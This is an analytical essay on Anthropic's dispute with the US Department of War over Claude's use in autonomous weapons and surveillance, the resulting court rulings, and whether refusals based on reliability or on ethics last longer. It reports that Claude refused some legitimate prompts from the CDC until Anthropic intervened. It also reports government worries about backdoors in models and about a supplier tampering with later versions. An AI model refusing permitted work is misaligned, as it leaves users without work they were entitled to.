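| Offer to the Department | Joint research to improve reliability | None |
| Would a model that made no mistakes end the objection? | Mostly | No |

In emails exchanged with Michael from December to March, Amodei explained that Anthropic considered Claude unsafe for both uses, based on its training and testing. He wrote on 15 January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He therefore presented even the surveillance limit as partly technical. A model that gathers more data than its user asked for is malfunctioning, and a better model might not do it.

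In court, the company also appealed to its principles. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, stated in a declaration that giving up the limits on both weapons and surveillance would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better weapons would not reduce that worry, because a government that wanted to turn an army of machines on its own citizens would find a reliable one more useful.

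A company can honestly have two reasons for refusing a use, just as a surgeon might decline an operation both because it is beyond her skill and because she thinks the patient doesn't need it. But a customer who fixes the technical problem will want to know whether the other objection remains. Amodei's statement suggests that for weapons it largely would not, since he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Someone who read only the January essay or Kaplan's declaration could reasonably have concluded that it would.

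### What evidence did Anthropic publish?

Amodei's February statement didn't include an error rate, a test description or a standard for a future model to meet. The district court accepted that he had explained the company's concerns to the Department in detail, but its order contains no test results. Anthropic published nothing comparable to the technical papers in which the software engineer David Parnas explained his resignation from a missile-defence panel in 1985.

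The public evidence supports only the claim that nobody has shown today's systems to be reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei's statement that they are "not reliable enough" sounds stronger, like a finding that they fail. Anthropic's usage policy is closer to the evidence, since it describes prohibited uses as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

The weaker claim may have been enough. If the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use a system, as it does on a party offering an expert witness in court, then the Department had to show that Claude could choose and attack targets safely. It would be hard to justify an exception for a general-purpose language model that had never done this job.

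Anthropic was also badly placed to run the tests. The Department and cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model before putting it into service, using prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic didn't conduct or supervise these evaluations, so the Department probably knew more than Anthropic did about how Claude handled military work, but the Department published no results either. Joint research would have given both sides the same evidence, but Amodei said the Department had not accepted his offer.

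Still, Anthropic could have done more to support its claim. A few hundred simulated engagements, with civilians and friendly troops among the targets, might have been enough to show that Claude failed a strict standard. Publishing the details could have helped an enemy, but the company could have given them to the Department in confidence and released only the error rates. Without those rates, outsiders had to take the company's word that Claude was too unreliable.

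### How the Department answered

The Department's main answer was that the use of a weapon is up to the law and the military, not the supplier. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". US law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. The Department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

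This argument is stronger than Hegseth's language made it sound. Unlike a chief executive, a government answers to voters, who can remove it if it uses weapons recklessly. If the Department already tests its weapons before using them, it can also reasonably ask why a software supplier should decide when they are ready. Amodei had conceded that the Department makes military decisions, but he argued that declining to supply something is a different kind of decision because the military can still buy it elsewhere.

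The Department thought the distinction would be unworkable in practice. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that during a battle. In the litigation, he also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

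The district court noted that nothing in the record showed what worried the executive. The question might have been about whether Claude could do the task, or whether the operation was moral or legal. Amodei had told the Department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop it. But the executive's motive didn't matter much to the Department, because a commander who depends on Claude has a problem if the supplier might object for any reason.

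Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes this argument without the accusations of bad faith. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that results when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Hegseth also told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that existing law, its contract and its own technical safeguards would prevent the uses that Anthropic had refused. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and later apologised for the message's tone. OpenAI's agreement shows that Anthropic's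 refusal had little chance of keeping AI out of weapons, though it is not evidence that OpenAI's model can pick targets accurately.

### The Department's own case about unreliability

The Department also argued that Claude was unreliable. Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

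Much of this was wrong about how Claude works. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed model doesn't change on its own and that the company cannot access it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department can test before accepting. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

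The remaining concern is real, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model and a test may miss a hidden fault. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But these descriptions apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

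The argument also seems to conflict with the demand for unrestricted use. If a model is too unpredictable for an intelligence database, it is hard to see why it could be trusted to launch missiles under a different contract. The Department could reply that it distrusted the supplier and had no particular complaint about the software. That position is coherent, but it concerns Anthropic's intentions, so measuring Claude's errors could not confirm or refute it.

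A customer may also call a model unreliable because it refuses to do what the customer asks. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The district court described one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. For a disease researcher who needs an answer, a refusal is no more useful than a model that is unable to answer. By this measure, a developer that makes its model refuse tasks it does badly makes the model less reliable for the customer, even though the refusals also make accidents less likely.

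### Support from competitors' employees

Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing personally, supported Anthropic in both courts. The district court counted 38 of them in the California case. They argued on technical grounds that a person should stay involved in decisions to kill, because today's models are less reliable in situations unlike their training and can present invented information as fact. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating such risks openly.

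The support from employees of Anthropic's competitors is more credible because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. They also build the same kind of system and saw the same faults in it. But they offered expert judgement without new measurements, so the public still had no error rate for Claude or any similar model in a weapon. Their employers didn't adopt Anthropic's position.

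Former service secretaries and retired officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did Catholic moral theologians. The D.C. Circuit's list of outside briefs includes only one for the Department, Thayer's. A limit justified on both technical and moral grounds can attract people who accept only one of them, which helps in a public dispute.

### Should the limit have covered targeting advice?

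Other critics thought Anthropic had refused too little. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and several human rights groups argue that if AI models are too unreliable to attack targets on their own, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets to a person. The model makes the same mistakes in both cases, and an officer under pressure may approve whatever it suggests.

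Anthropic's limit didn't cover this. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude he was proud of, and he called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". His statement suggests a reply, which is that professional troops exercise critical judgement that the machine lacks. If they do, an officer and the model together should make fewer errors than the model alone.

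How much an officer's review reduces wrongful attacks depends on how many of the model's mistakes the officer catches. Suppose a model recommends 200 targets and is wrong about 10 of them. An officer who has time to check the original images might catch eight mistakes, leaving two wrongful attacks. An officer with a minute for each target might catch two, leaving eight wrongful attacks, nearly as many as with no officer. A second fingerprint examiner who already knows the first one's answer also catches fewer mistakes.

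Anthropic published no figure for this, so its choice of where to set the limit depends on an untested assumption about officers. The critics haven't measured it either. Their argument still allows some uses with a person involved, because an analyst who asks Claude to summarise a captured document can usually check the summary against the original before anyone acts on it. But it does show that a company setting a limit based on reliability can't assume that every use with a human involved is safe. It would have to test the human and the model together, at the speed the military would use them.

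### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also set aside the designation under section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which is quite different from openly insisting on a contract term.

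Lin's finding of retaliation relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Department had worked under the limits for two years and praised Claude throughout. She also stressed that the Department was free to choose another vendor, and her ruling doesn't require it to buy anything from Anthropic.

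The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September under the 2018 Act, by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). It found that the risk remained even though Anthropic can't reach deployed models, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

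The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the ban. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's explanation. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Department had responded by giving it more work. The Department kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

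Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the Act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition, which appears to be a mistake.

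The two rulings can both stand for now, since they concern different laws. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California hasn't returned the company to the Department's supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described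 the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### Would a different reason have helped?

Under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act, a better reason for refusing would probably not have protected Anthropic. Suppose one developer trains its model to refuse to select targets because the model chose wrongly in 10% of tests, and another does so because it believes machines should never kill. Both have denied the customer a function by changing the product. If motive is irrelevant, the government could designate either developer, however good the first one's test data. The Secretary would still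 have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the majority gave him wide discretion on both findings.

The form of the refusal may matter more than the reason. A developer that refuses to sell at all has nothing in the Department's supply chain to manipulate, though the government might then try to compel it to sell. A developer that sells the model, hands over its test results and lets the Department decide how to use it withholds nothing. The ruling is hardest on a developer that sells its model for most purposes but excludes the few it thinks are unsafe. Warranty law gives a seller good reason to exclude a purpose its product can't serve, and this kind of limit is the most useful for most customers, because they can still use the product for everything it does well. If the ruling stands, defence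 suppliers will have an incentive to replace such limits with warnings, which customers can ignore.

First Amendment protection doesn't depend on which reason a company gives, either. Lin held that Anthropic's explanation of "the practical and moral reasons" for its limits was protected speech, and she did not distinguish between the two kinds of reason. The majority in Washington also accepted that the company's advocacy was protected. The judges disagreed about whether the Department had punished Anthropic for explaining its refusal or excluded it for refusing.

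Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the litigation provides no precedent on whether Anthropic was right about its model. No judge compared Claude's error rate with a soldier's or asked what rate would be tolerable, as a judge might before admitting an expert's testimony.

The Department had heard Anthropic's technical case in private for weeks without changing its demand. At the meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and set the deadline anyway. Lin's findings still give some support to the idea that Anthropic would have done better by discussing only failure modes and not its values, since the private emails stayed cordial and the Department's anger was about the publicity.

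## Which lasts longer, a refusal based on reliability or one based on ethics?

If the Department of War had accepted Amodei's offer of joint research, and the research had succeeded, Anthropic would have lost its main reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Critics object that any reliability-based limit can end this way. Their argument, the expiry objection, has four steps:

1. A developer refuses a use only because its system makes too many errors at the task, or because nobody has shown that it makes few enough.
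2. A later version passes a suitable test in the conditions where people will use it.
3. The developer then has no reason left to refuse.
4. It must therefore allow the use or admit that it had another reason.

A refusal based on reliability lasts until a new version of the system passes a test of the task itself. General progress in AI is not enough to end it, and it can return if a later version does worse.

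How long a refusal based on reliability lasts depends on how fast the system improves. Suppose a model picks the wrong target in 10% of tests and its error rate halves every year. It will meet a 1% standard in about 3.3 years and a 0.1% standard in about 6.6 years, so making the standard ten times stricter adds only 3.3 years. Real progress is less regular. The failure rate of the best face recognition software in NIST's tests fell slightly faster than this between 2014 and 2018, but then took until the mid-2020s to halve again.

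Some opponents of autonomous weapons consider it a serious fault that an objection based on reliability can expire. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely mainly on the argument that these weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers. The paper says this argument has a "possible expiration date" and invites endless disputes about whether engineers will fix the problem. The argument also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians. Governments might respond by restricting the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas, instead of banning them.

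For people who object only to the errors, it is an advantage that a refusal based on reliability can expire once the system improves. If nurses miss one urgent patient in seven and a new triage model misses one in 50, a developer that still refuses to supply it may be leaving patients worse off. A refusal that can expire also gives the customer a reason to pay for testing and improvements. Whether expiry is a fault depends mostly on whether the use would be acceptable if the system worked. Rosert and Sauer think the use they oppose would still be unacceptable, so they need an objection that better software wouldn't remove.

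### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Philosophers call an objection contingent if better technology could remove it, and in-principle if it could not. The best-known challenge to contingent objections comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that machines may eventually be better than people at distinguishing soldiers from civilians and at avoiding harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain, both of which the laws of war require.

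His argument starts with how badly soldiers sometimes behave. In a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Many also would not commit to turning in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, including 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

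Arkin then argues that the causes of this behaviour need not apply to machines. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear, and it can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. He concludes that robots would still break the rules sometimes but could do so less often than soldiers, and that engineers should work towards this because fewer civilians would die.

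Arkin admitted it was too early to know whether this would work. Nobody had yet built software better than people at telling fighters from civilians, or turned the laws of war into rules a machine could apply. His survey figures also can't be used as the error rate a machine has to beat, because they measure attitudes and admitted mistreatment, not how often soldiers attack the wrong people.

Human Rights Watch (2016) replied that it would be unwise to assume engineers will solve these problems. Recognising a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender, requires judging people's intentions as well as having good sensors. This is a strong reason to demand evidence, but it is a prediction that machines will fail at this, so it would lose its force if one succeeded.

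The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the comparison with soldiers. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that Arkin's standard relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view, which judges actions by their results. Someone who rejects that view may say that each civilian has a right not to be attacked, so a machine that wrongly kills five civilians where soldiers would have killed 20 has still wronged those five.

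### Objections to a weapon that makes no mistakes

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offered two objections meant to apply even to a weapon that always chose the correct target.

One ethical objection is that machines can't exercise moral judgement. A machine could do so only if someone could write moral judgement as a complete set of rules. Many philosophers think no one can, because any set of rules will sometimes give an answer that seems plainly wrong. If they are right, a machine can at best imitate the decisions of a person with good judgement.

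The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) answers that programmers may not need to write the rules, since a machine can learn from many examples. Today's language models learn largely this way, so the reply is stronger now. But it doesn't prove that the models make moral judgements, and Purves and colleagues doubted that any computer could have the consciousness or practical wisdom that such judgements might require.

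Their other objection concerns motives:

1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs something like beliefs and desires.
3. Machines have neither.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore can't kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person.

To make this plausible, they compare the weapon with a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but can't appreciate why killing is serious. Many people would be uneasy about a government that deliberately sent large numbers of such soldiers to war, even if the soldiers made no mistakes.

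Critics reply that results matter more than motives. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a conscientious soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the extra victims by pointing to the soldier's good intentions. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. Young would rather deploy a weapon that can't act for bad reasons than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones.

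Purves and colleagues say their objection always counts against autonomous weapons, but they concede that other considerations may outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A government could therefore agree with them entirely and still deploy a sufficiently accurate weapon.

Another objection that sounds permanent may also depend on the machine making errors. Sparrow argued in 2007 that waging war is permissible only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths. He thought that if a machine decides whom to kill, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can do so. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that if the weapon never makes a mistake, it is unclear why it matters that nobody could be held responsible for one. Sparrow later relied less on blame,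 arguing that respect for an enemy requires a person to decide whether that enemy lives or dies.

Skerker and colleagues object that when soldiers on opposing sides give up their right not to be attacked by each other, they give it up only to beings that can have duties in return. A machine can't have duties because it can't understand the value of a life. A commander can't pass the permission to kill on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's files may not send them to another firm. On this view, a long-range missile is different because a person still chooses its target.

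Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on a contested theory of soldiers' rights. It also covers less than a reliability-based limit would. It doesn't apply to a machine that shoots down incoming missiles, because such a machine attacks nobody who has given up a right. A developer could still refuse to supply the machine if it often hit airliners.

Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue that a machine that kills people violates their dignity by treating them as data points. Critics reply that dignity has no agreed definition, and that it makes no difference to victims whether a person or a machine kills them. Rosert and Sauer answer that lawyers already work with vague ideas such as proportionality, and that a society that no longer has to think about killing may lose its moral restraint. Better software would not weaken the dignity argument, but a government that finds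 "dignity" too vague can already reject it.

### Have moral refusals lasted longer?

Google's pledge on weapons is a good test of whether companies that refuse on principle hold out longer than those that cite technical faults. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of Google employees resigned over Project Maven in May 2018. In June, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also announced "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

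Fortune (2025) reported that Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI, but didn't mention the promises. Google would instead judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Neither the explanation nor the new test showed that AI weapons had become less harmful. The pledge lasted six years and eight months, about two months longer than Axon's largely reliability-based refusal to put face recognition on body cameras.

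On 1 May 2026 the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Alex Turner, a researcher who had tried to stop the deal from inside, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". A Google director left over the military contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*), and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over them in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A staff revolt helped produce the pledge in 2018, but these departures did not restore it.

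IBM's refusal was partly a matter of wording. In June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Three years later IBM signed a contract with the British government for a system that matches fingerprints and faces. The Home Office's contract notice (2023) lists face matching for law enforcement as the project's last stage. The contract was worth £54.7 million, corrected from the £65.7 million first given in the notice, according to Biometric Update.

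IBM denied breaking its promise. It told Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that the system compares suspects with a database and can't scan crowds on video. That may satisfy the wording of the 2020 letter. But three months after the letter, IBM had said that matching one face against many was the kind of face recognition most likely to violate human rights, and the British system does this. TechSpot found that the letter had disappeared from IBM's website and that archived copies suggest the company removed it in early 2022.

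OpenAI changed its position with less publicity. Its usage policy had listed "military and warfare" as an example of banned activity with a high risk of physical harm. In January 2024 the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as protecting software from hackers, fit its mission. Its agreement with the Department of War came two years later.

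### How Pfizer enforced its refusal

Pfizer did much more to enforce its moral refusal. In May 2016 it said it objected to the use of its products in executions and restricted the sale of seven drugs that states used, or might use, in lethal injections. It would sell them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers that agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they wanted the drugs for patients. Pfizer also said it would monitor sales and act against buyers that broke the rules.

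Other companies had already made similar decisions, and *The New York Times* reported that Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of federally approved drugs for executions. Since 2011 the European Union has also required exporters to get permission before selling certain anaesthetics that could be used for executions, so a European supplier that changed its mind when a state offered more money would still need permission to sell.

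The controls were not perfect. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas's prison department of misleading it to obtain vecuronium bromide, a paralysing drug made by Pfizer, and sued to get it back. Arkansas kept the drug and executed four men that April.

States also found ways around the refusals. They bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, and passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret. Some switched to drugs that had been used less often in executions. Alabama used nitrogen gas to execute a prisoner in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025. Pfizer has not announced a reversal, so its refusal has outlasted Google's, but executions have continued.

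### What made the limits last?

| Refusal | Reason | How the company enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons | Moral | Its own published principles | Dropped after six years and eight months |
| IBM, general-purpose face recognition | Moral | Stopped selling the product | A contract for face matching three years later |
| OpenAI, military use | Risk of physical harm | Usage policy | Removed in January 2024 |
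| Microsoft, face recognition for US police | The lack of a national law | Terms for its hosted service | Still in force in 2023 |
| Pfizer, executions | Moral | Contracts with distributors and certificates from buyers | Kept, though at least one state got round it |

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes a refusal last. Reversals also attract more attention than promises that companies keep. But Google, IBM and Pfizer all gave moral reasons and had very different results, so the kind of reason can't explain much of the difference.

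Control of supply explains more about how long a refusal lasts than whether it was based on reliability or ethics. Pfizer could choose its distributors and bind them by contract, but Google's principles bound nobody outside the company, and its managers could rewrite them in a blog post. A contract or a law makes a refusal harder to reverse because somebody else has to agree to the change.

Money probably mattered too. A few dozen executions a year use very small quantities of drugs, and Pfizer risked its reputation with doctors if it supplied drugs for them. Refusing military work became more expensive for Google and OpenAI as demand for it grew. In 2025 the Department of Defense awarded each company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

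Microsoft's limit suggests that a refusal can last even if the company says in advance what would end it. In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a law governing its use. Three years later Congress had not passed one, and Microsoft told Wilding that its policy still barred state and local police from using the service. If Microsoft had started selling to police anyway, anyone could have seen that its condition had not been met.

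If a developer publishes the standard behind a reliability-based limit, outsiders can tell whether the system passed or the developer gave in. It is harder to show that a developer has abandoned a moral principle too soon, because it can say it has reconsidered, or that the principle never covered the new contract.

### Planning for the day the system passes

A developer that expects its limit to expire can decide beforehand how that should happen. It could publish a statement like the one for the customs model and add rules for retesting. The permission should cover only the version that passed, so each new version is restricted until it passes too.

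The rules also have to prevent a system from passing by luck. Suppose a developer will lift its limit after 300 new cases without an error. A version with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the customer submits ten such versions, each tested on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer could require any version that passes to do so again on another 300 cases, which would reduce that chance to about 2%.

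An outside tester can protect both sides if the contract makes its result binding. The developer then can't raise the standard after a version passes, and the customer can't declare success on its own evidence. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, could only advise. For weapons, the tester would need access to secret and realistic cases, so the parties might have to accept a government laboratory that doesn't answer to the officials buying the system.

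A developer that also has a moral objection should say so at the start and state which restrictions would remain if the system passed its tests. A company that sells triage software might promise to allow unsupervised use once the software misses fewer than 2% of urgent patients, but still insist that any patient can ask for a person to review the decision. The hospital then knows what it would gain by paying for the tests. If the moral objection would rule out the use entirely, the hospital should know that before it spends anything, because no test result would change the developer's answer.

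## Is a reliability objection free of moral and political judgement?

A developer can separate its technical objections from its moral ones only if the technical ones contain no moral judgements. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of US military projects, thought his contained none. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, which the press called "Star Wars". He objected that nobody could ever trust the software, and wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments" and that he did not object to developing weapons in general.

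### Parnas's argument

Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The software would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. The computer scientist Kevin Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, sets out Parnas's argument for students roughly like this:

1. Programmers can't know what the software must deal with, because that depends on what an intelligent enemy decides to do.
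2. Nobody can test the software realistically, because a realistic test would need data from an attack that nobody has seen.
3. Nobody would have time to repair the software during an attack.
4. Therefore nobody could be confident that it would work the first time it was needed.

Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. Even a minor change to such software needed extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, and faults still appeared in battle. Programmers corrected many of these faults on the spot, sometimes after flying out to a ship by helicopter, but a missile attack might last only 30 minutes, leaving little time for such repairs.

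He also explained why passing some tests is weak evidence about untested cases. In most engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the result, so an engineer who has tested a beam under two loads knows roughly how it will behave under a load in between. But in software, changing one digit can make a program follow a path that nobody has tested, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all.

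Parnas rejected several possible remedies, including mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Computer-checked proofs now cover much larger programs, so that objection is out of date. His other objection still holds, because a proof doesn't help if the specification describes the wrong decoys.

### The panel's alternative design

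The rest of the panel continued without him, and the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985) concluded that engineers could develop the software within several years if they chose the right design for the whole system. The panel criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software that coordinated them as an extra, at less than 5% of the cost.

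The panel preferred to divide the satellites into small battle groups that could act mostly on their own information. Tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% and would make the system much harder to test. If the groups hardly depended on each other, engineers could test a few and estimate how the whole system would perform. Military planners already did this with nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners could assume that about 80% would in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's.

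The panel admitted that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war, so its answer depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose each of three layers of defence would stop 800 of 1,000 warheads on its own. If the layers fail independently, about 8 warheads get through all three, but if every layer misses the same 200, all 200 get through. Independence is a reasonable assumption for broken parts, but a poor one when an enemy is looking for a trick that works against every copy of the same software.

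Bowyer sums up a public debate that autumn as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, replying "We can build it". Bowyer thinks Parnas was essentially right, but adds that most people who accept Parnas's argument still think a defence against a handful of missiles might be possible, because engineers could build in a lot of spare capacity.

Later experience with smaller missile defences mostly supports Parnas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, the Patriot system hit six targets on a test range but missed at least 28 of 29 Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the missiles broke up and spiralled unpredictably. Crews also ran the system for days at a time instead of hours, which let a timing error build up in the software. As a result, one missile got through and killed 28 Americans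 the day before the corrected software arrived.

A newer version of the Patriot missile defence system did much better in Iraq in 2003. By the US Army's count, it stopped all nine threatening missiles, although it also shot down two friendly aircraft. Soldiers can learn to trust such a system against a familiar kind of missile, but only by using it in war, and nobody could learn to trust a defence against thousands of nuclear missiles that way.

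### Where politics came in

Parnas took his standard from Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. That goal required an almost perfect defence, because a single warhead can destroy a city. Parnas could fairly say that he had judged the software by the customer's goal and not by his own views.

The panel measured the system against a different goal. It didn't expect early versions to give a "near-perfect" defence, but thought they could make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Both sides could have been right, because a system might be far too unreliable to protect cities and still good enough to make an attacker hesitate. Software engineers have no special authority to choose between those goals.

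Parnas went beyond his technical finding when he told the SDI office that "Most of the money spent will be wasted", as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. That follows from the finding only if an imperfect defence would be worth little. Some of Reagan's supporters later argued that SDI was worth the money even if it could never have worked, because the Soviet Union damaged itself trying to respond. Nobody can refute that argument by studying the software, whether or not it is true.

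### Were the critics helping a cause?

Other computer scientists accused SDI's critics of disguising politics as expertise. The files of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", include drafts of a reply to the critics. The July draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), accuses them of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), more politely expresses the fear that they had "exaggerated the relevance" of their technical knowledge.

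The drafts also contain technical arguments. No principle of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be. AT&T's telephone-switching program was about as long as the one proposed for SDI, and it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. A defence also doesn't have to be perfect to deter an attack.

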